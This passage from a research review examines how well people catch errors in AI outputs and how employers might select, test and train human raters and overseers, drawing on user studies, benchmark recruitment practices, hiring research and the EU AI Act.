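More elaborate prompting raised the model's own scores to 66% and 67%, still well below the scores of people who used it. Participants said they asked for individual facts before asking the whole question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them early. They also asked the model whether each option was true or false, using a new conversation for each. For the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

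In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and suggested that some of the success on the exam questions may have come from a simpler strategy, in which people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they didn't consult the model. They also did worse when they restarted the conversation, as someone would to cross-examine the model. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

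The participants scored 75%, which they could have done using this strategy without examining any arguments. The questions had four options, so people who know 43% of the answers and guess the rest will score 57%. If they instead copy the model's answers to the questions they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those too, they will score 76%.

The transcripts don't prove that people answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. People tend to ask more about harder questions, so careful checkers would also have sent more messages about the questions they got wrong. On the story questions, the number of messages had no relationship with accuracy, and that strategy would be expected to produce a score of 72%, five points below the actual score. Looking up quotations may have helped there. The strategy will stop working as models improve, because it depends on people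 knowing things that the model doesn't.

### Research that makes people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. In the first, 192 people each discussed four two-option questions with GPT-3.5, after reading advice based on the methods that Bowman's participants had described. The model's direct answers were right on three of the four questions (75%). People who had talked to it were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to copy its direct answers.

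Each participant faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants got it right. In 20 of those cases, the model happened to support the right answer when the participant asked. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both, so questioning the model exposed its error for about a fifth of all participants.

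In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to judge 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, a judge estimated the probability that each of two options was right, read GPT-4's answer and gave a new estimate. The judge then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. The judges knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%).

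After about 16 hours of research each, the judges were right 74% of the time. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 wrote for checking its own answer, and these judges were right 73% of the time. For the 12 questions the AI got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the lists' suggestions would lead a nonexpert toward the right answer.

The judges could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, since research raised their confidence in the AI's right answers more than in its wrong ones. But on average it raised their confidence in both, and confidence in wrong answers rose even in a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer.

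The judges' notes suggest how this happened. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Another looked up the suggested questions to see whether the results agreed with the AI's answer, and they did. Both searches could in principle have turned up evidence against the answer, but neither judge seems to have considered how likely that was if the answer was wrong.

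Failing to find a contradiction supports an answer only to the extent that the search would have found one if the answer were wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30% of the AI's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. A judge who starts 75% sure that an answer is right should become 80% sure after finding no contradiction and 33% sure after finding one.

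Even an ideal judge will therefore become more confident in wrong answers when a search finds nothing to contradict them. But the ideal judge's average confidence across all the wrong answers, including those the search does contradict, falls from 75% to 66%, while the real judges' average confidence rose. The real judges may have missed contradictions, explained them away or read too much into finding none. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The experiment had no comparison group that waited 20 minutes without doing research, so some of the increase could also come from people getting used to an answer.

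### How much judges differ

If some people resisted this effect much better than others, an employer could look for them. Recchia and colleagues measured the log odds that each judge gave to the correct answer, and found that they varied less between judges (a standard deviation of 0.29) than between questions (0.85). If the average judge gives the correct answer to an average question a probability of 75%, a judge one standard deviation better would give it 80%. The average judge would give 88% to the correct answer on a question one standard deviation easier.

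Even the small difference between judges may have little to do with catching errors. Suppose two judges believe everything the AI tells them, and so catch no errors, but one is always 95% sure and the other 80%. Because the AI is right three-quarters of the time, the first judge gives the correct answer average log odds of 1.47 and the second 0.69. That gap is more than two and a half times the standard deviation of 0.29.

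Accuracy isn't affected by boldness in this way, and it varied little between judges. Its standard deviation was 4 percentage points among judges who saw only the AI's answer and 6 among those who also received research questions. Luck alone can produce a standard deviation of about 6 points on a 48-question test.

The AI's answers may have hidden real differences in the judges' ability. Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing what the AI had said. They were right 73% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 judges who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all the judges. The group was small, and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random. But the effect is plausible, because people who defer to an AI that is right 75% of the time will score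 about 75% whether they are good or bad at research. Bowman and colleagues left two participants out of their results because both did better alone than the model did. One was apparently gifted at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

Participants recorded their screens, but Recchia and colleagues don't describe what the two best researchers did differently. They converted 72 of those two researchers' recordings into text and trained GPT-4o on them, hoping it would learn to research questions as well as those two had, but its answers didn't improve.

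Professional experience in medicine or law, or having learned an artificial language, didn't reliably predict how well the judges did. This is limited evidence against expertise, because only 16 of the 116 participants reported medical experience, 10 reported legal experience and 3 reported experience with artificial languages. The analysis also measured the effect of medical experience across all 48 questions, although that experience would mainly help with the 12 on surgery.

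### Where programmers' checks fail

The judges' research could have gone wrong at any step. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traced where programmers' checks failed. The researchers asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that the automatic tests caught in two, and had a silent defect that they missed in the other two. The participants knew that these tests covered only basic functions.

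One task was to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge would not reveal the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). The researchers used logs, messages and video to work out how far each attempt got.

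| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic check | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
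| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested for a specific problem. Most participants did more than they had to, but much of that work couldn't have revealed the defect. When participants did produce evidence of the defect, they understood it in 30 of 35 cases. The hardest part was apparently thinking of how the code might be wrong, and asking the agent to "check the code" leaves that to the system that made the mistake.

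Programming skill seemed to help, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects (2 of 12), intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57% (8 of 14). But participants rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and seven were advanced. With so few cases, the beginners' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 45%, and the advanced programmers' from 33% to 79%.

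A larger study found no such link. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, short statements that test whether a program's output is right. Programming experience, Python skill and practice in writing assertions did not predict accuracy. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.62, the same as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment with reasoning puzzles.

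#### Confidence and time

Neither study found that people felt less sure when they missed an error. Kaufman and Murali's participants rated their confidence at about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 whether they were right or wrong. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants gave 4 or 5 out of 5 to 34 of the 43 solutions (79%) in which they had left a silent defect. An employer who asked for a second review only when the overseer felt unsure would have missed most of these defects.

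Time spent was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of the difference arises because someone who finds a defect then has to repair it and test the repair, so these averages don't show that an overseer who took twice as long would catch more.

Kaufman and Murali's participants only had to give a verdict, and the difference in time was smaller. They took 123 seconds on average when they correctly rejected a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted it. This suggests that much of the gap in the other study was time spent correcting errors. The remaining difference may be partly due to suspicion, since people who think they have found an error will stop to make sure.

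### Habits that separate catching from missing

The clearest difference between catching and missing a silent defect was whether the participant built a test for a particular way the code could fail. Of the 40 attempts that included such a test, 26 ended with the defect fixed, compared with 2 of the 31 attempts without one.

One of Kaufman and Murali's examples shows why general checks aren't enough. A language model wrote an assertion to test a function that takes two lists of numbers and returns the numbers that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. The assertion passes on both examples in the function's description, but it wrongly fails if a shared number appears twice in the first list. Only 10% of the participants who saw the assertion recognized that it was wrong, though trying it on such a list would have revealed the problem.

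An overseer can come up with that test by going back to the requirements. According to the description, the result has no repeats, so a careful reader can ask what happens when the input has some. A participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues did this with a task that required the code to ignore capital letters. The participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test this requirement, tested it and found the defect. Neither study measured how much this habit helps, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for targeted tests.

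In a follow-up by Kaufman and Murali, ten programmers thought aloud as they judged five assertions each. They often compared an assertion with the function's description, one requirement at a time. All ten did this at least once on most of the assertions that people in the larger experiment had found easy. The method works well when the assertion omits a requirement, but less well when it mentions every requirement and gets the logic of one wrong, as in the example with repeated numbers.

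The ten programmers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of their 50 judgments and got 7 of those wrong. They got only 4 of the other 38 wrong. Intuition may be a poor method, or people may fall back on it when the problem is too hard to check any other way.

Recchia's judges seem to have most needed the habit of looking for evidence that an answer was wrong. A judge with a legal question, for example, could have searched for an exception that would make the other option correct. Recchia's first experiment offers some support for this. Half of the participants had to read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it, and this group was more accurate than the others when the model's direct answer was wrong. However, the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and overall accuracy didn't clearly improve.

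It is also uncertain how often overseers find an error by searching for a counterexample. The ten programmers judged an assertion to be wrong 29 times, and in 18 of those cases they had worked through an example in which it would fail. But in 14 of the 18, they already suspected a problem and used the counterexample to confirm it. The same may be true of the targeted tests in *Looks Fine to Me*. A programmer who notices something odd while reading the code will naturally test for it, and the error is then credited to the test. If so, telling overseers to build more tests would help less than the figures suggest, because they would still have to notice what to test.

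Nobody can test everything, so overseers also have to choose which answers to examine. In the grading workshops by Faas and colleagues, participants felt better about other approaches than about checking every answer. Some worked out what the AI was bad at and looked for points it had awarded wrongly, some made sure borderline cases were graded fairly, and some focused on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Participants were reporting which approaches they liked, so these findings don't show which ones caught errors.

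### Are these habits traits?

An employer can select people for a checking habit only if they keep it from one task to the next. The best evidence that they might keep it comes from the ten programmers who thought aloud. One began every judgment by tracing the logic step by step, another relied on comparing requirements, and a third consistently worked through examples. But each made only five judgments, all in one session, and those who used more methods weren't clearly more accurate. People may have a stable style of checking without being reliably good or bad at it.

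Success at catching defects looked much less stable. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 16 of the 36 participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. If every participant had the same 39% chance of catching each defect, luck alone would produce about 17 such people. Two defects per person are far too few to rule out real differences between participants, and the link with programming skill suggests that some exist. A trait such as need for cognition could also matter, but neither this study nor Recchia's measured it.

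Whether participants caught a defect depended more on the task than on the person. They caught the silent defect in the billing task 75% of the time, but only 8% caught one that merged back-to-back classes. Recchia likewise found that questions differed more than judges did.

Feedback may have changed how people checked. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, which over 90% did in both rounds. But the share of attempts with a targeted check rose from 50% to 63%, and the share in which the participant recognized the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

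Participants who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't spend more time or run more tests than those who gave themselves lower ratings. But when a participant reported being more thorough than usual, they had typically spent longer and run more tests. The 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.9 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. A candidate's claim to be careful may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully they will check answers. But if a rater admits to checking one answer less carefully than the others, that could be a good reason to have someone else look at it.

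An obvious failure also seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second result comes from just six people. The tasks also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after adjusting for that. If the effect is real, an overseer of a very reliable system will be less careful most of the time, because almost every answer follows a correct one.

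## How raters should be selected and tested

Developers usually have to choose raters before they know how many errors those people will catch. OpenAI explained how it made this choice for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It found contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI, and compared them in four ways:

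- Candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as violent or political material, and OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its researchers.
- They ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI again measured their agreement with its researchers.
- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

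The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, but made the final choice subjectively. This was a sensible way to find people who handle sensitive material well, but it did little to test whether a candidate could catch an error the researchers had missed.

### Credentials, interviews and trial tasks

As AI systems took on professional work, developers began to recruit professionals to evaluate it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems with people on tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI, which ran the project, recruited experts with at least four years' experience (14 on average), who also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Other experts from each occupation then compared the finished work without knowing who or what had produced it, and each comparison took over an hour.

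Other projects set a trial task. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level tasks, required three years of practice and an exam in the subject. Candidates then did a sample of the work under the real instructions, and a senior specialist could accept it, return it for revision or reject it. *AgenticVBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on video editing, screened about 50 people and accepted 20, using portfolios, interviews and a calibration exercise. It favored candidates who could identify common production failures, a skill close to what an overseer needs.

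Some developers let contractors choose the raters. The vendors that supplied experts for the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used skill assessments, checks of past employers and interviews led by a recruiter or an AI. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking language models, also required experts to use such models and know roughly how developers fine-tune them. However, in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many silent defects programmers fixed.

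*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, calls for reports to include the number of graders and their qualifications. Graders without enough expertise may misjudge technical answers, and a small group may give unreliable scores. But even two graders with the same doctorate could differ greatly in how many errors they catch.

### The flaw in selecting for agreement

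A trial task is only as reliable as its answer key. Suppose candidates judge 100 answers as right or wrong and are scored against the researchers' own verdicts, 10 of which are mistaken.

| Candidate | Verdicts that are really right | Agreement with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 90% |
| Makes the same 10 mistakes as the researchers | 90 | 100% |
| Makes the same 10 mistakes and 10 more | 80 | 90% |
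| Makes 10 mistakes, all on other answers | 90 | 80% |

An employer who hired the candidate with the highest agreement with the researchers would choose the second, and couldn't tell the first from the third. The fourth is as accurate as the second but scores 20 points lower on agreement. If the researchers made mistakes because the AI's answers were persuasive, selecting for agreement favors people who are persuaded by the same wrong answers.

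Using agreement as a low cutoff does much less harm than ranking candidates by it. All four candidates would pass a 75% cutoff, while someone who guessed would score about 50%. Agreement can therefore screen out people who don't understand the task or don't try, but it's a poor way to find the best raters.

Agreement among the raters themselves has the same weakness. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and two possible verdicts, and the experts made their mistakes independently, each would be right with a probability a that satisfies

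a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71

which gives about 82%. If they shared a weakness, such as a preference for polished formatting, they could agree just as often and be right less. Some of the comparisons also had no single right answer, because the experts considered style and appearance as well as correctness.

Developers sometimes collect more opinions until the experts converge. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI specialists rated how far AI could automate work tasks. At least two specialists rated each task, and the researchers added reviews to keep the spread of ratings small. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was still only 0.54 for one type of rating and 0.51 for the other. Adding raters makes the average more stable, but they can outvote the one specialist who noticed a problem.

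### Raters who hand the work to an AI

A rater can also meet an agreement target by pasting each item into a chatbot. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an AI grader to imitate their experts. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. An employer would need about 340 comparisons, each taking over an hour, to tell from agreement rates alone whether a rater was secretly using such a grader.

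A rater's use of a chatbot does the most harm when the chatbot makes the same mistakes as the system under review. If both are the same model, the developer gets the model's evaluation of its own output instead of a human judgment. If many raters consult the same chatbot, their verdicts are also no longer independent.

*AgenticVBench* barred human editors from using agentic AI systems when it collected their work for comparison with AI agents. To enforce such a ban, an employer can supervise the selection test, ask for screen recordings during later work, and include errors that popular chatbots are known to miss. A rater who catches these errors under supervision but stops catching them at home may be using a chatbot, or may be bored. An employer who allows raters to use AI should choose the AI and test the person and the AI together.

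### A test with planted errors

A better test would measure how well raters reject wrong answers and accept right ones, which is what the employer wants.

1. Collect realistic work. The answers should resemble those the rater will review, and candidates should have the same time and tools as they will on the job.
2. Establish which answers are right and keep the key hidden. Specialists with much more time than the candidates should check every answer. A sample report in *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes a key that two extra experts checked, after which the developer dropped every question on which they disagreed. This makes the key more reliable but may remove the hardest questions.
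3. Plant errors in some of the verified answers. The test designer then knows where each error is, even if no specialist would have spotted it.
4. Leave the other answers correct, including some that look odd. Record the share of errors caught and the share of right answers rejected as two separate scores, from which the employer can also calculate d′. Candidates should say what is wrong with an answer, so that a lucky rejection doesn't count as a catch.
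5. Ask for a confidence rating with every verdict, to see whether candidates are more confident when they are right.
6. Include several subjects. A candidate who does well only in their own field may have the right knowledge for one job but no general skill at oversight.
7. Repeat the test with fresh answers when the AI system changes, because a new model may make different mistakes and candidates may share old questions.

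The video repair tasks in *AgenticVBench* include a good example of a planted error. One task uses just under four minutes of a Formula 1 broadcast with two stretches swapped. Every frame looks normal, so someone who searches for frozen pictures or bad sound will find nothing. But the lap counter and the driver positions shown on screen jump out of order. A candidate has to think of a way the video could be wrong and look for evidence of it, and this is the step where most of the programmers' unsuccessful checks failed.

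The scoring gives 35 points out of 100 for locating the defect, 60 for the repair and 5 for the file format. Scoring these separately is useful because a rater may only need to find the error. But the repair tasks have a serious gap as a selection test because every video contains a defect, so an editor who suspects everything never raises a false alarm.

Planted errors can also be too easy. A designer who changes a number at random may produce a mistake that stands out, while a model trained on human approval makes mistakes that people tend to accept. So the test should include real errors that earlier raters missed and specialists later found. AISI suggests testing people who audit AI systems' work in a similar way, using real vulnerabilities in code the auditors haven't seen before.

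### How many errors the test needs

If a candidate's true catch rate is p and the test contains n errors, luck alone makes the measured rate vary with a standard error of

standard error = √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

A candidate who truly catches 50% of errors could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70% on a test with 20 planted errors, because the standard error is 11 percentage points. With 100 planted errors, the standard error falls to 5 points and the likely range narrows to 40% to 60%.

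Suppose one candidate catches 60% of errors in the long run and another catches 40%. On a test with 20 errors, the weaker candidate has a 13% chance of doing at least as well as the stronger one. With 100 errors, the chance is about 0.3%. Candidates with closer catch rates are much harder to rank. A test would need about 200 errors to reliably tell a 50% rate from a 60% rate.

An employer can't get these numbers from ordinary work. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, a candidate would have to review about 5,000 answers to see 100 errors. At five minutes per answer, that would take over 400 hours. A test in which 100 of 200 answers contain errors takes about 17 hours, which is still long enough that employers should pay candidates for it.

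The test also needs to include enough right answers from the system, especially when the system is accurate. If a system is right 95% of the time, an overseer who fixes half its errors improves accuracy only if they change fewer than about 2.6% of its right answers to wrong ones. With 100 right answers in the test, the standard error at that rate is 1.6 percentage points, which is too large to separate a safe candidate from a harmful one. With 1,000, it falls to 0.5 points. An employer could use short answers that are quick to judge for this part, if they are realistic enough.

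AISI expects that human auditors of AI systems may see a stream of material in which nearly everything is fine. A test full of errors doesn't measure how well someone stays alert in those conditions, so the employer has to plant occasional errors in everyday work and remove them before anyone uses the output. At one planted error per 100 answers, a rater who reviews 50 answers a day will see 100 planted errors in 200 working days. Planting errors more often would produce a result sooner, but would make the work less like the job the rater is being tested for.

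### How much selection can improve the raters

The benefit of selection depends on the test's predictive validity, its correlation with later performance, and on how choosy the employer can be:

gain = validity × selection intensity

Selection intensity is the average test score of the people hired, measured in standard deviations above the average for all applicants. If scores follow a bell curve and the employer hires the top fifth, selection intensity is 1.40. With a validity of 0.3, the people hired will perform 0.3 × 1.40 = 0.42 standard deviations better than applicants chosen at random.

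Suppose applicants catch 50% of errors on average, and their true catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. The gain of 0.42 standard deviations would raise the average catch rate to about 54%. This is worth having when missed errors do serious harm, but raters would still miss almost half of all errors. If raters differ as little as Recchia's judges seemed to, the gain will be smaller.

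Hiring only the top tenth raises the gain to 0.53. Hiring only the top hundredth raises it to 0.80 but requires testing 100 people for every hire. A longer test may be cheaper. With the same 10-point spread between applicants, lengthening the test from 20 planted errors to 100 would raise a validity of 0.30 to about 0.40, because less of each score would be luck. The gain from hiring the top fifth would then be 0.56, slightly more than the gain from hiring the top tenth with the shorter test.

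### Work samples, ability tests and questionnaires

Psychologists have studied the validity of ordinary hiring methods for decades. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the following estimates. The third column applies the formula above, and the last shows how many standard deviations higher White candidates score than Black candidates on average.

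| Method | Validity | Gain from hiring the top fifth | White–Black gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| General mental ability test | 0.31 (updated: 0.23) | 0.43 (0.32) | 0.79 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.21 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
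| Years of experience | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

These figures describe overall performance in ordinary jobs, so applying them to people who oversee AI is an extrapolation. A planted-error test is a kind of work sample, but its validity is unknown and could be higher or lower than 0.33.

Years of experience, which some projects rely on to select raters, predict almost nothing about how well a rater will perform. A minimum of three or four years may still keep out beginners. Above that, employers have little reason to prefer a candidate with more experience, although the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong advice better than their colleagues.

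Sackett and colleagues conclude that samples of the work itself generally predict performance better than "signs", general traits that psychologists judge relevant to the job. Validity also varies a lot between settings. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but it falls below 0.18 in about one setting in ten. Work samples have a lower average but are the steadier choice, since their validity falls below 0.21 in about one setting in ten.

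#### The dispute about ability tests

The estimated validity of mental ability tests was 0.51 in 1998 and has since fallen. Researchers still argue about why, and much of the argument is about a correction for range restriction. If an employer hires only the top fifth on a test with a validity of 0.3, the correlation among the people hired will be only about 0.15, because the low scorers are missing. Researchers who have data only on employees therefore adjust the correlation upward.

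Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier analyses adjusted the correlation between ability-test scores and job performance too much to account for missing low scorers. About 80% of the studies had tested people already in the job, whom employers had mostly chosen by other means, so few low scorers were missing. Defenders of the older figures reply that employers have long used ability tests and many of those workers had probably taken one. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) supports the tests' continued use.

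Newer data support the lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2024) combined 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and found an average uncorrected correlation of 0.16.

The best argument for giving overseers an ability test is Shaw and Nave's result for fluid intelligence, though that result may not hold for problems the overseer can't solve. An ability test also can't show whether someone rejects too many right answers. It might be useful as a cheap first filter when there are thousands of applicants, followed by a planted-error test for those who remain.

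Questionnaires are an even weaker basis for hiring, because their validities are low and applicants can guess which answers an employer wants. An employer who wants to combine methods would do better to add a structured interview, for example by asking candidates to describe how they once found a serious error in someone else's work.

### Who gets excluded

A realistic work sample can still exclude one group much more than another. Given the average score gap between White and Black candidates on work samples, a cutoff that admits 20% of White candidates would admit about 6.5% of Black candidates, a ratio of 0.33. With the average gap for structured interviews, the ratio would be 0.71. Both ratios are below 0.80, a common benchmark in US hiring.

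According to *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024), employers can usually drop mental ability tests from a set of hiring methods with little or no loss of validity, and doing so substantially reduces these differences. Reaching a ratio of 0.80 still lowers validity somewhat. The analysis covered six methods, including structured interviews and questionnaires. It didn't cover work samples, so it doesn't show what would happen if an employer dropped them.

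A planted-error test may not have the same score gap between groups as other work samples. An employer can measure the gap and look for items that are hard for reasons unrelated to the job. For example, if only someone who knows an American idiom would notice an error, and the job doesn't require that knowledge, the employer should remove the item. Hiding candidates' identities, as OpenAI did when it selected the InstructGPT raters, also helps, but it can't correct an unfair test.

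#### Whose values the raters represent

A second objection is that a strict test narrows the range of people whose values shape AI systems. The InstructGPT raters were already a narrow group. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 75% were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. For legal reasons, OpenAI couldn't hire people by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which groups they could recognize sensitive speech. Expert panels can be skewed too. About 61% of the contributors to *Xpertbench* came from leading Chinese universities, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that recruiting experts can itself bias the sample.

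The objection is strongest when employers select for agreement on questions of taste or morality. Finding a joke offensive when the researchers don't is not a mistake in the way that approving a wrong dose is. If candidates lose points for both, the developer ends up with raters who share its opinions.

A planted-error test should contain only errors of fact, logic or function, and developers should use its scores only to choose people who check for such errors. For questions about values, developers can recruit a broad sample of the public and require only that people understand the task. When an answer raises both kinds of question, developers can ask raters separately whether it contains an error and whether they like it.

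Choosing a more diverse group of raters won't remove the developer's values from the data, because the raters would still receive the developer's instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled training data, then to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

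### Does skill on the test carry over to the job?

Irving and Askell ask whether judging ability transfers, and this is also the most serious problem for a planted-error test. The correlation between catching known errors and catching errors that nobody has identified might be close to zero. If so, even a perfectly reliable test would produce little or no gain.

A developer can study part of this problem by testing whether raters' scores in one subject predict their scores in another, and whether their scores on a weak model's errors predict their later scores on a stronger model's errors. If the correlation holds as the answers get harder, it is more plausible that it continues beyond the point where specialists can supply an answer key. If it shrinks with each step, high scores on easy errors are poor evidence that a rater will catch harder ones.

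These studies need many raters, because with only 100, a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true one from 0.11 to 0.47. They must also include some raters who did badly on the first test, since leaving them out would narrow the range of scores and hide much of the relationship, a problem called range restriction. An employer could hire a small share of applicants regardless of their scores and give them work that other people also check.

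### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act regulates the choice of overseers in general terms. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring and credit scoring and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

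- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of their own possible tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

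*Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Neither article defines competence, names a qualification or requires a test. Planted errors misled AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, which suggests that awareness of overreliance may also protect people less than the law's drafters hoped. These duties do not cover raters who only supply training data, because both articles concern systems in use.

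The duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them without changing either article's wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. High-risk systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

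The same amendment weakened a separate duty that already applies. The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

More detailed requirements may come from technical standards and from guidelines that the amended Act directs the Commission to write for both articles. Companies that follow the official standards can presume they comply with the corresponding rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. That standard covers quality management at AI providers.

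## What training, teams and tools add to selection

By the previous section's estimate, hiring the top-scoring fifth of candidates on a reasonable test might raise the share of errors that raters catch from 50% to 54%. An employer could also train ordinary raters, let them work together or give them better tools. The best evidence on how selection, training and teamwork compare comes from research on people who forecast world events.

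### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran tournaments in which university teams predicted political and economic events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, had thousands of volunteers estimate the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. Brier scores measured their accuracy by adding up the squared gaps between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if it didn't). Someone who calls an event 90% likely scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

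*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the project ran inside the tournament. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a 45-minute course in probability, and some to teams that shared news and criticized each other's reasoning online. After the first year, they picked the 60 best forecasters, about the top 2%, named them superforecasters and put them in five elite teams. The table shows second-year scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the period each question was open.

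| Group | Average Brier score | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no course | 0.39 | – |
| Alone, with course | 0.36 | 8% |
| Team, no course | 0.32 | 18% |
| Team, with course | 0.28 | 28% |
| Superforecasters, in elite teams | 0.19 | 51% |

The last row doesn't measure selection alone, because the researchers put the superforecasters in teams together. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that superforecasters stayed accurate for two years instead of falling back toward the average. But *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. At that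 correlation, people picked for one excellent year should lose about a third of their lead in the next. The elite teams and extra effort may have prevented that loss.

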